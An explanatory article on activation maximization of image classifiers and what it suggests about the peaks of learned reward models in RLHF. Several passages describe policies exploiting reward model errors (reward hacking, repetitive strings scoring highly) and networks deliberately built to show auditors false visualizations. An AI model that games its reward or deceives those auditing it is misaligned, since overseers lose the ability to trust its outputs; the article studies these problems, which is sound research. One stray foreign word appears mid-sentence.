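# What activation maximization shows about where learned reward models peak

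## What are activation maximization and a reward model, and how do they correspond?

Activation maximization is a way of studying a trained neural network by searching for the input that gives one of its neurons or outputs the highest value. Much of the work has been on image classifiers, where the search produces a picture of whatever the chosen output responds to most strongly. A reward model is also a trained neural network. It learns from people's choices between competing answers, then takes an answer written by an AI system and scores its quality with a single number. Developers use this score to train other AI systems, especially the language models behind chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

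A researcher can search for the answer that a reward model scores highest, just as one can search for the image that a classifier scores highest as "bell pepper". Training a language model against a reward model is already roughly this kind of search, on a much larger scale. We may therefore be able to learn about reward models from the images that researchers found to maximize classifiers' scores, provided that the two cases are alike in the relevant ways.

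### Changing the input to raise a score

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before, and the network's weights set how strongly each of those numbers counts. An image classifier ends in a layer with one neuron for each category it can recognize, and each neuron's activation is the raw class score for its category. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

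Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea of a preferred input to neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Researchers studying an artificial network can inspect its inner workings, so they can use a computer to build the preferred input from scratch instead of only testing existing pictures.

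The usual tool is gradient ascent. Write a(x) for the activation that an image x produces. The gradient of a(x) lists, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The search starts from random noise or a blank image, computes the gradient, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

new x = old x + step size × gradient of a(x)

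The search stops when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a set number of steps. The computation is nearly the same as in ordinary training, except that it adjusts the image instead of the weights. There are many local maxima, so gradient ascent may stop at a minor one. In what follows, "peak" means the highest-scoring input that a given search finds, which may not be the highest-scoring input possible.

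Nothing in this procedure asks the image to look like anything. Fleuret, in *Optimizing inputs*, a set of lecture notes, gives the reason: training taught the classifier to tell categories apart, so an input that maximizes its score "has no reason to be 'realistic'". Researchers therefore usually subtract a penalty R(x) that is large for unnatural images, and maximize

a(x) − λR(x)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty of this kind is a prior, a term that here also covers constraints and image generators that serve the same purpose. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took R(x) to be the sum of the squared pixel values, measured from the average training image. One pixel is enough to show the effect. If the score is 3x, it rises without end as x grows. Subtract 0.5x² and the best value is x = 3; triple the penalty to 1.5x² and it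 is x = 1. The prior decides where the peak lies as much as the network does.

The experimenter must also choose which score to maximize. Simonyan and colleagues, whose network sorted images into 1,000 categories, used the raw class score because a search can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. If two classes score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 percent. Lowering the second score to −3 raises that probability to 99 percent, though the first score hasn't changed. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximizes the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" neuron too, perhaps even more strongly, since the two antelopes look alike. They favour the logarithm of the probability, which has a better theoretical basis and works well in practice. Activation maximization is still used on newer kinds of network. *Representation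 Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies it to vision transformers, and to intermediate layers as well as final outputs.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model learns to score answers from human choices between them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four texts in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), because people found it hard to give consistent absolute scores. Labelers for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

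A reward model is usually a language model with a different output layer. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally outputs a probability for each possible next token. To make a reward model, developers typically replace that output with a small layer that computes a single number from the network's final internal state (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The reward is therefore the activation of one output neuron, so the formula for activation maximization applies to it unchanged.

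The standard way of fitting the number to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), the model takes the probability that a person prefers A to be

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 73 percent, by the same arithmetic as in the two-class softmax above. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, training shifts the weights to raise B's score relative to A's. Over many thousands of comparisons, this process raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers the scores of rejected ones.

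The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73 percent and the same losses. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and developers set it by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that answers written by its labelers averaged zero, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did the same with human-written summaries. The shift could even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss, because every comparison is between answers to the same prompt. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

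The gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people would prefer one to the other. If an answer scores 8 points above its rival, the model predicts that it will win about 2,980 comparisons for every one it loses. No one collects enough comparisons to check such odds, and reward models are far less accurate on ordinary comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that reward models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by the labelers whose choices they were trained on and 69.6 percent of those made by other labelers. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people, since the training labelers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. These accuracy figures also apply to the sort of answers labelers saw. They don't directly measure how a reward model scores off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike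 anything in its training data, and a search for the highest score may end at one.

### Training a language model against the score

The language model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

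An experiment by Ziegler and colleagues comes very close to activation maximization. They trained a policy to continue passages from books, but instead of a reward learned from labelers, they used a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive, which is the number it computes just before converting it to a probability. With no further restraint, the policy came to produce strings such as "easily easily easily", which the classifier scored at about +8, or 99.97 percent positive.

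The usual restraint is a reference policy, a copy of the language model from before reward training. For a given prompt, with π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy, the training objective is to maximize

average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses y drawn from the policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy:

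KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all responses y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The divergence is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each response's probability. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one plain and one gushing, and the reference policy gives the plain answer 90 percent of the time and the gushing one 10 percent. If the trained policy gives each half of the time, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 with natural logarithms. A policy that always gushes has a divergence of 2.30, and an unchanged policy has a divergence of zero.

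If the reward model scores the plain answer 1 and the gushing answer 3, then with β at 1 the unchanged policy achieves 1.2 after the penalty, the even split 1.49 and the always-gushing policy 0.70, so the even split is the best of the three. With β at 0.1, the figures are 1.2, 1.95 and 2.77, and the always-gushing policy is best. Changing β affects how far the policy moves towards the gushing answer, but not whether that answer deserves a score of 3.

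Developers cannot sum over every possible text, so they estimate the divergence from sampled responses by comparing the log-probabilities that the two models give each token. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations, as of 2026, use a KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common rationale that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy near "the range where r is valid", and Stiennon and colleagues wanted its outputs to stay similar to those the reward model had seen in training. Both groups also wanted the penalty to keep the policy's responses varied. In the book-passage experiment, the reward depended only on sentiment, so the penalty alone kept the text coherent and on topic.

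Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising the learned score after true quality has started to fall. True quality is whatever the score is supposed to measure, as judged by people, an experiment or a stronger model standing in for them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" against overoptimization, because it limits how far a faulty reward can move the policy without correcting the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training for reasoning omits the penalty. However, one of its examples used rewards computed by fixed rules, not by a learned network with a peak of its own, so that example is weak evidence about reward models.

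### How far the two correspond

| Role | Activation maximization on images | Reward training of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Score to maximize | Class score | Reward |
| Thing scored | Image | Response |
| What restrains the search | Image prior, with strength λ | Reference policy, through a KL penalty with strength β |
| Test of the result | Whether people recognize the object | True quality |

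Reward model training suits this kind of search better than classifier training does, a difference the top row doesn't show. Adding the same number to all of an image's class scores leaves its probabilities unchanged, so a classifier's training compares classes for one image and never directly ranks different images by their score for one class. Gradient ascent on the raw class score relies on that ranking. Bradley–Terry training does rank responses to the same prompt, as a search over responses requires, but the ranking is only supported for the kinds of response that people compared.

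Activation maximization also returns one image per run, whereas reward training returns a distribution of responses. An image prior applies to each image separately, but the KL penalty is an average over everything the policy might write, so a strange response that the policy produces very rarely adds little to it. Image researchers can narrow this gap by adding noise at every step, which the plain method does not do, so that the search samples many images.

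Gradient ascent on an image depends on being able to change a pixel's brightness by any small amount. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a token such as "love" can't be adjusted slightly to raise the reward. However, because the vocabulary is finite, every one-token response can be scored. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scoring about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. Even the smaller vocabulary gives some 16 billion two-token responses, so longer answers require a search that skips most candidates. Reward training avoids the problem by adjusting the policy's weights, which vary continuously, and the policy then generates the tokens.

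*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes ReQueST, an algorithm that generates hypothetical behaviour to examine a learned reward. A person judges the behaviour, and the algorithm fits the reward model to those judgments. In simulated tests that included a car-racing game, it exposed reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward, before any agent acted on the learned reward. The method needs a generative model of the environment, and its user can adjust how realistic the hypothetical behaviour is. Anyone who maximizes a learned score makes the same decision when setting λ and β. The問題 is what lies at the peak of such a score, and whether a prior keeps the search among inputs for which the score is still meaningful.

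## What does a search find at the peak of an image classifier, with and without a prior?

With no prior or a weak one, the search usually ends at an image that people cannot recognize but the classifier assigns to the target category with near certainty. Stronger priors lead the search to images that people can recognize. In the few experiments that measured both, the more natural images usually had lower scores.

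### Searches with little or no prior

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave activation maximization its name. They applied it to neurons inside small networks trained without category labels on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. The search began with random pixels and, after each gradient step, rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values). The resulting patterns looked like parts of images, and for a given neuron, nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised the team because such a neuron's activation is a highly irregular function of the image.

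Simonyan and colleagues applied the search to the class scores of a much larger network, trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories. They started from a blank image and used the squared-pixel penalty described earlier. A viewer can make out dog faces, fox ears and cup handles in the results, but they did not report how confident the classifier was in these images.

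In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeated the search with small changes. Gradient ascent on a category's probability produced mostly unrecognizable images that the classifier, AlexNet, labeled with 99.99 percent confidence. They called these "fooling images".

Most of their experiments used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each category, picks one of these at random, alters it and runs the network on it. If the network's confidence in any category is higher than it was for that category's best image, the new image replaces the old one. They tried two image encodings. The direct encoding stores every pixel separately, so the images start as random noise. The indirect encoding stores a small network that computes a pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry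 and repetition.

On a network that classifies handwritten digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99 percent within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like digits. Direct encoding, which produced static, was less effective on AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was 21.59 percent, though 45 of the 1,000 categories had images above 99 percent. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11 percent in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs it classified correctly was 86.7 percent, so its confidence could not separate those photographs from the indirectly encoded images.

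The indirect encoding can produce recognizable pictures. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used it to evolve images by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's labels for those images often agreed with the names people gave them. The search for high confidence did not produce recognizable pictures, but its images did have some features of their categories. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. To get high confidence, an image needs only the features that set its category apart from the other 999, so it doesn't have to show a whole baseball. Many of the images repeated one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the confidence often fell slightly.

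Many of the evolved images fooled more than one network. A second AlexNet, trained from different random starting weights, gave the same top label as the first to 64 percent of the images evolved for either one. Agreement between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, was about 20 percent, where chance would give about 0.1 percent. Averaging the confidence of three networks did not prevent fooling, since evolution still found images that scored above 90 percent for 231 categories. Retraining with fooling images as an extra category cut the ImageNet network's median confidence in evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, but fifteen rounds of retraining did not protect the digit network.

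Some networks can be fooled with hardly any search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier, which assigned more than 50 percent confidence to some digit for 98 percent of them. For a network that sorts small colour pictures into ten categories, moving random noise one step along the gradient for a chosen category produced a fooling image for that category 75 percent of the time on average. They concluded that the geometric designs in the evolved images came from the encoding, and that much plainer patterns would also have fooled the networks. The indirect encoding therefore worked rather like a prior, but one that favours regular patterns instead of natural ones.

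### Why the peak can lie so far from any photograph

Goodfellow and colleagues explained these results with the simplest possible score, a weighted sum of the pixel values:

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three colour values per pixel, so n is 150,528. Suppose each value runs from −0.5 (none of that colour) to 0.5 (full), with mid-grey at 0, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, in no visible pattern.

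Suppose a photograph's values all lie 0.25 above or below mid-grey. If the photograph is unrelated to the category, about half of its values will have the same sign as their weights, and the score will be close to 0. If it shows the right object, the signs might agree for 51 percent of the values, giving a score of 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.25 × (0.51 − 0.49), or about 7.5. A classifier could sort photographs well using such small differences in agreement.

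If every value of this photograph moves by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record, in the direction of its weight's sign, no one would see the change. But each value adds 0.01/255 to the score, and together they add 5.9, nearly as much as the object itself contributed. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.015. In general, aligned changes of size ε add ε × m × n to the score, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. Images are so vulnerable to aligned changes because they have many thousands of values, and this gain grows in proportion to n, while the effect of random changes grows only with its square root.

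A search that starts from scratch isn't limited to small steps, so it can set every value to 0.5 or −0.5 to match the sign of its weight, which gives a score of 753. No photograph of the object comes close to that score, because it would have to match the weights at every value, and an image that does so looks like static.

Deep networks are not weighted sums, and later measurements count against treating them as nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined a common kind of network, made of many linear pieces joined together. It found that a normal image and its adversarial version (the same image with a small change chosen to mislead the classifier) lay on different pieces, whereas they would lie on the same piece if the linear account were literally true. The network also switched pieces more often along the misleading direction than along a random one.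 The worked example shows that a large number of dimensions is enough to produce such peaks, but a deep network may produce them less directly.

Nguyen and colleagues gave a more general reason in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. A classifier models the probability of a category given an image, p(class | x), but not p(x), the probability that the image would occur at all. It divides the whole space of images among its categories, so the region it assigns to "lion" may be far larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence even if it is far from any photograph of a lion. This argument doesn't depend on linearity, and it suggests adding some version of p(x) to the search as a remedy.

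### Penalties, blurring and random movement

Every prior is a rough substitute for p(x). *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) arranges priors on a scale from no restraint, which leads to images like those above, to searching only among real photographs. Feature visualization is another name for activation maximization.

A norm penalty, the weakest of these priors, reflects only the assumption that natural images rarely have extreme pixel values. Researchers can subtract the penalty from the score or apply it by multiplying the image by a number just below 1 at each step. In the linear example, the image that maximizes w·x − λ × (sum of squared values) is x = w/(2λ), which is the same static at lower contrast. In a deep network, changing the contrast can also change which pattern scores best, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the penalty made their images more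 recognizable.

They also found that the penalty, which multiplied the image by 0.99 at each step, lowered average confidence from 99.99 percent to 98.59 percent. The drop is large in odds, from about 10,000 to 1 to about 70 to 1, but looks small in percentages because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. The full drop may be even larger, because the search without a penalty was set to stop once it reached 99.99 percent.

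Smoothness penalties assume that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Total variation, the best-known one, adds up the differences between neighbours, and the search subtracts the total from the score. Blurring has a similar effect without any explicit penalty:

new x = blurred old x + step size × gradient of a(x)

With blurring, fine detail survives only if the gradient restores it at every step. Olah and colleagues note that blurring amounts to a squared penalty on each frequency in the image, with heavier penalties for finer detail. It therefore discourages the sharp edges of real objects along with the noise. To avoid this, some researchers use a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges. When Nguyen and colleagues blurred more heavily and took smaller gradient steps, some images became clearer, but many categories never reached 99 percent confidence.

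Random transformations rely on a different assumption, that an object remains the same object if it moves, turns or changes size a little. Before each gradient step, the algorithm randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image, so the search raises the average score over many versions of it. This is very effective against static. If the image that scored 753 in the linear example is shifted by one pixel, its values no longer line up with their weights, and the score falls to around zero, give or take 2. A pattern made of broad patches would lose much less. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 5 degrees, changed their size by up to 5 percent, and then shifted them again.

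Random shifting came into use with DeepDream, a Google program that became famous in 2015 for filling photographs with eyes and animals. DeepDream maximizes the sum of the squared activations of an entire layer instead of one neuron's activation. The gradient of a squared activation is twice the activation times the activation's gradient, so the neurons that already respond most have the most influence on each step. If part of a cloud weakly excites neurons that respond to dogs, the search makes that part more dog-like, those neurons respond more strongly, and the next step goes further in the same direction. The search usually starts from a photograph, which also helps keep the result recognizable.

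### Working with frequencies instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The Fourier transform computes the strength and position of each wave from the pixel values. In natural images, the broad waves carry most of the energy. Olah and colleagues therefore had gradient ascent adjust the waves instead of the pixels, scaled so that broad waves changed faster than fine ones. They treated colours similarly, using the correlations between colours in the training images.

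With this parameterization, the search can still reach every image, and each image has the same score as before. The peaks are therefore where they were, and only the search's path to them changes. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the parameterization should count as a prior. Their searches kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the searches had not reached a maximum when they stopped. Yet with every other restraint switched off, the new parameterization still appeared to reduce the fine noise. At least some of its benefit may therefore come from stopping before the noise builds up.

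It also failed on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The resulting images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs have, which had not happened with older networks. Adding more random transformations did not solve the problem.

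Their own method, MACO, turns the preference into a rule. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases. This choice relies on experiments showing that people recognize objects mainly by phase. Because the search can't change the magnitudes to raise the score, there is no λ to choose. MACO also adds a little random noise and randomly crops the image to about a quarter of its size on average, then enlarges the crop.

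Fel and colleagues then removed parts of the method one by one and recorded the class score each time, using a vision transformer called FlexiViT. They also measured how far the images were from photographs of the same category in a network's internal features. FID, a standard measure, compares the whole set of generated images with a set of photographs. On both measures, lower scores mean more natural images.

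| Search | Class score | Distance from the category's photographs | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 5.12 | 572 | 211 |
| MACO without crops | 8.18 | 680 | 299 |
| MACO without crops or noise | 11.7 | 707 | 325 |
| Fourier parameterization with transformations | 3.22 | 673 | 259 |
| Fourier parameterization without transformations | 12.4 | 736 | 313 |

(The second and third rows also omit a transparency mask, which hardly affected the class score.)

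These figures are the clearest evidence of how much a prior lowers the score. Most of the drop comes from the random transformations, which lower the score by 6.6 points with MACO and 9.2 with the Fourier parameterization. When both methods run without transformations, fixing the magnitudes lowers the score by only 0.7, but it also makes the FID slightly worse. The two work best together. Complete MACO scores higher and produces more natural images than the Fourier method with its transformations, so a larger drop in score does not guarantee a more natural image. The table has no row for photographs, so we can't tell whether a typical photograph would score above or below 5.12.

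Fel and colleagues tested MACO images made for a network called ResNetV2 on six other classifiers, which identified the intended category for 82 to 97 percent of them, compared with 20 to 64 percent for the Fourier method. *VITAL* (2025) reports a lower rate with a zero-shot classifier, which assigns labels without special training on that set of categories. The classifier's first choice was right for 13 percent of MACO images made for ResNet50, a related network, compared with 69 percent of real ImageNet photographs. The settings differ, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. But MACO's images may contain features that only networks with the same training recognize, just as fooling images carried over from one AlexNet to another.

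VITAL, a recent attempt to make the method work on modern networks, guides the search with statistics of the internal features that real images produce. Its developers describe the images from MACO and the Fourier method as highly repetitive and their own as cleaner. They find that most methods struggle on two modern designs, vision transformers and ConvNeXt, and acknowledge that every method, including theirs, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. A newer design has not removed the misleading images from the search space. Zhu and Cangelosi, whose work includes vision transformers, also used activation maximization to generate adversarial examples.

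### Searching through an image generator

The priors so far describe simple properties of natural images, such as smoothness. A photograph of a dog also has one head and four legs in the right places, and none of these penalties can express that. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, handed the job to a second network that had learned to draw. Their method, deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM), works as follows:

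1. Take a trained classifier, here a close relative of AlexNet called CaffeNet, and cut it off at a late layer. The part that remains turns any image into a code of 4,096 numbers.
2. Train a generator to turn such codes back into images. Its training rewards images that match the original, images that produce similar features in CaffeNet, and images that a third network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones.
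3. Freeze the generator, and choose a neuron to maximize in the network under study, which may or may not be CaffeNet.
4. Start with some code, let the generator draw the image, and measure the neuron's activation. Compute the gradient back through both networks, to find how each of the 4,096 numbers affects the activation.
5. Change the code a little in the direction that raises the activation, apply a small norm penalty, and clip any number that falls outside the range typical for real images. Repeat from step 4.

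The search changes only the code, not the pixels directly. A small change to the code might move, enlarge or recolour a whole object, but the search mostly can't make the tiny, unrelated pixel changes of the linear example. Results depended on which CaffeNet layer the team took the codes from. Codes from earlier layers produced repeated fragments because each number in them controls only a small area. Codes from a later layer, where each number affects the entire image, produced coherent objects.

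The images were the most realistic that activation maximization had produced, partly because the researchers tried random combinations of penalty strength, step size and number of steps, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its neuron and how recognizable it was, so picking the settings with the highest activation would not have been a reliable way to get the best images.

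The generator also worked better with some networks than with others. It worked well with a network of CaffeNet's design that had learned to classify places, such as ballrooms and jail cells, even though the generator had learned only from ImageNet. The images got worse as the network's design differed more from CaffeNet's. GoogLeNet's images were poorer than CaffeNet's, and ResNet's were poorer still, although ResNet was the most accurate of the networks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the generator was too closely fitted to CaffeNet's features, or that the gradient deteriorates on its way back through a deeper network, but they did not settle which. In either case, the quality of the image depends on how well the generator and the classifier fit together, so a poor image may not mean that the classifier has learned poorly.

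Paired images show how the choice of search space affects the result. The network is an extended version of InceptionV1 trained on a classification task using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Its late layers contain channels, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same feature in different parts of the image. For each channel in one of these layers, one search maximizes the average activation by changing pixels, and another maximizes it among the outputs of StyleGAN2, a generator that produces realistic images. Only the search space differs, so it accounts for the visible difference between the two images. Every StyleGAN2 output is also an arrangement of pixels, so the highest activation among its outputs cannot exceed the highest among all images. In practice, either search could reach the higher activation, because gradient ascent may stop at a minor peak. The activations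 don't settle whether the realistic image is a better guide to what the channel detects.

### Adding the probability of the image

Generators still leave the search without an estimate of p(x). DGN-AM also tended to return the same composition every time, for instance a close-up of one plant against a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed both problems by starting from Bayes' rule. For a chosen category,

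p(x | class) is proportional to p(x) × p(class | x)

The second factor is the classifier's output and the first is the prior. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives an update with three parts:

new x = old x + ε₁ × gradient of log p(x) + ε₂ × gradient of log p(class | x) + random noise

The first part makes the image more like images in general, the second moves it towards the category, and the noise keeps the search from settling on one picture. With enough small steps and suitable settings, the images become approximate samples from p(x | class).

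Earlier methods are special cases. Setting ε₁ and the noise to zero gives the search that produces fooling images. A norm penalty amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve, because the logarithm of a bell curve is a constant minus a multiple of x². The penalty of 0.5x² in the earlier one-pixel example corresponds to a bell curve with a variance of 1. This assumption describes photographs very poorly, since an image of independent random pixels would satisfy it perfectly.

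To get a better p(x), the team used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from its input. The difference between its output and its input points towards more probable images, and dividing that difference by the variance of the training noise approximates the gradient of log p(x). When this was applied directly to pixels, the autoencoder modelled images poorly and the search moved slowly from one kind of image to another. The best version applied the same idea to the codes of a generator like the one in DGN-AM, and its images were more varied and often close to photographic. The weight on the probability term was only 0.00001, against 1 for the classifier, so the realism presumably came mostly from the generator. Larger weights on the probability term pulled the images away from the category and towards generic pictures.

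Realistic images could still get high confidence from the classifier. To display their results, Nguyen and colleagues discarded every sample the classifier gave a probability below 97 percent, and still had more than enough to fill a grid with 400 images. Both a good picture and static can get a probability close to 1, so probability is a poor measure of how much a prior lowers the score a search reaches. The raw class scores that Fel and colleagues recorded are more informative.

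Fooling images reappeared when the team replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions. Given a caption, the search often found a reasonable picture, but some results were unrecognizable and still scored highly for the intended caption. It also did badly with people and giraffes, which were not categories in the generator's training data. The team suggested that the gradients for a caption's ten to fifteen words might conflict, and that the captioning network was easy to fool. The generator, which had worked well with the classifier, made misleading images harder to find but could still produce some of them.

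Classifier guidance applies the same sum to diffusion models, the type of generator behind many current image tools. A diffusion model begins with pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, and in learning to do this it learns an estimate of the gradient of log p(x) for images at every level of noise. Guidance adds the classifier's gradient at each step:

gradient of log p(x) + s × gradient of log p(class | x)

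The classifier also has to learn from noisy images, because an ordinary one would be off-distribution for most of the process. Setting s to 1 corresponds to Bayes' rule. A higher value is roughly like raising p(class | x) to the power s, and makes the images more typical of their category and less varied.

Using a probability instead of a raw score limits the classifier's influence on the search. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of the right object 50 percent and a patch of static 99.99 percent. With s at 1, the static scores higher overall only if the photograph is less than twice as probable under the prior. With s at 10, that threshold rises to about 1,000 times, and a good model of natural images would still reject the static easily. But if the search used the raw scores from the linear example, 7.5 for the photograph and 753 for the static, rejecting the static would require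 a prior that made the photograph more probable by a factor with more than 300 digits. A reward model also outputs a raw score with no built-in upper limit.

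## Can a natural-looking peak be believed?

People might draw two conclusions from a realistic peak, and each needs separate evidence. Suppose a network has learned to predict how strongly a region of the brain responds to pictures, and a search for its highest prediction ends at a picture of a face. They might conclude that the network responds to faces, and also that the brain region would respond strongly to this picture. The first conclusion can be true even if the second is false, because the network could be wrong about the brain. With a reward model, the second kind of conclusion matters more, because developers want answers that people would judge to be good.

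A strong prior makes even the first conclusion harder to draw. *VITAL* notes that when the search runs through an image generator, it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the network and which come from the generator.

### Networks built to show a false picture

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change the picture it gives for a unit (a neuron or channel) without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They show that activation maximization is unreliable in this sense by building networks for which it produces false pictures.

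Their first method adds a "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1, the network also known as GoogLeNet. Let F be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers, and D the activation of a unit that responds to donuts. A small extra classifier, E, examines the input image and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualization search. Three further units combine these numbers:

B = max(0, D − kE)

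C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F, say 100. A photograph of a feather might give F = 20 and D = 2. E is 1 for a photograph, so B is 0, C is 20, and A equals F. During a search E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces an image of a donut, even though A responds to feathers in photographs.

The classifier E can easily tell photographs from visualization images, because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. After training on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images saved at various stages of visualization runs, it correctly classified 99.49 percent of new images. The team gave every unit in the last layer its own circuit and shifted the pictures by 100 places, so that each category displayed another category's picture. This reduced the network's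 accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They also made a unit display the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter containing a fixed image.

Switching off all the random transformations in the search changed the prior and made the images look very different, but E still detected them just as accurately. However, the proof that the circuit works assumes that search images and photographs never overlap. A prior that confined the search to natural images would break this assumption and leave E with nothing to detect.

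The second method needs no classifier. It exploits the fact that visualizations usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. The team added an extra term to each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50:

new activation = old activation + max(0, s − t)

where s is the response of an added filter and t is a threshold that no photograph reaches. If photographs give s values up to 10, then t can be 10, and the extra term stays at zero in normal use. A search that pushes s to 60 gains an extra 50, so the added filter decides what the search draws. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change at all.

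This method was harder to apply to a network trained to resist adversarial examples, because some photographs activated its units slightly more than the visualizations did. The team had to lower the threshold, which reduced accuracy by 0.14 percentage points. They acknowledge that a search could avoid the trap by stopping at a moderate activation instead of maximizing it, though someone who knew about this could adapt the trap.

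Building either kind of network requires control of its weights. A company might build one to hide a bias from an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an auditor should not rely on visualizations of a network that someone else trained. But the two constructions do not show that ordinary training produces anything similar.

### How an ordinary network processes the picture

To find out whether normal networks have a related problem, the team compared how an unmodified InceptionV1 processes photographs and visualizations. They picked ten categories at random and made ten visualizations for each. At every layer, they measured how similarly two images activate the units, using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest. They rescaled the results so that, on average, two photographs from the same category score 1 and two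 from different categories score 0.

If the network processed a visualization of "cat" the way it processes photographs of cats, the visualization would score close to 1 against those photographs. The scores were close to 0 over roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that a cat photograph's activations were no more similar to those of a cat visualization than to those of a photograph of an airplane or a pizza. The scores rose in the last third, but some rise is expected there because the search directly maximizes an output at the end of the network.

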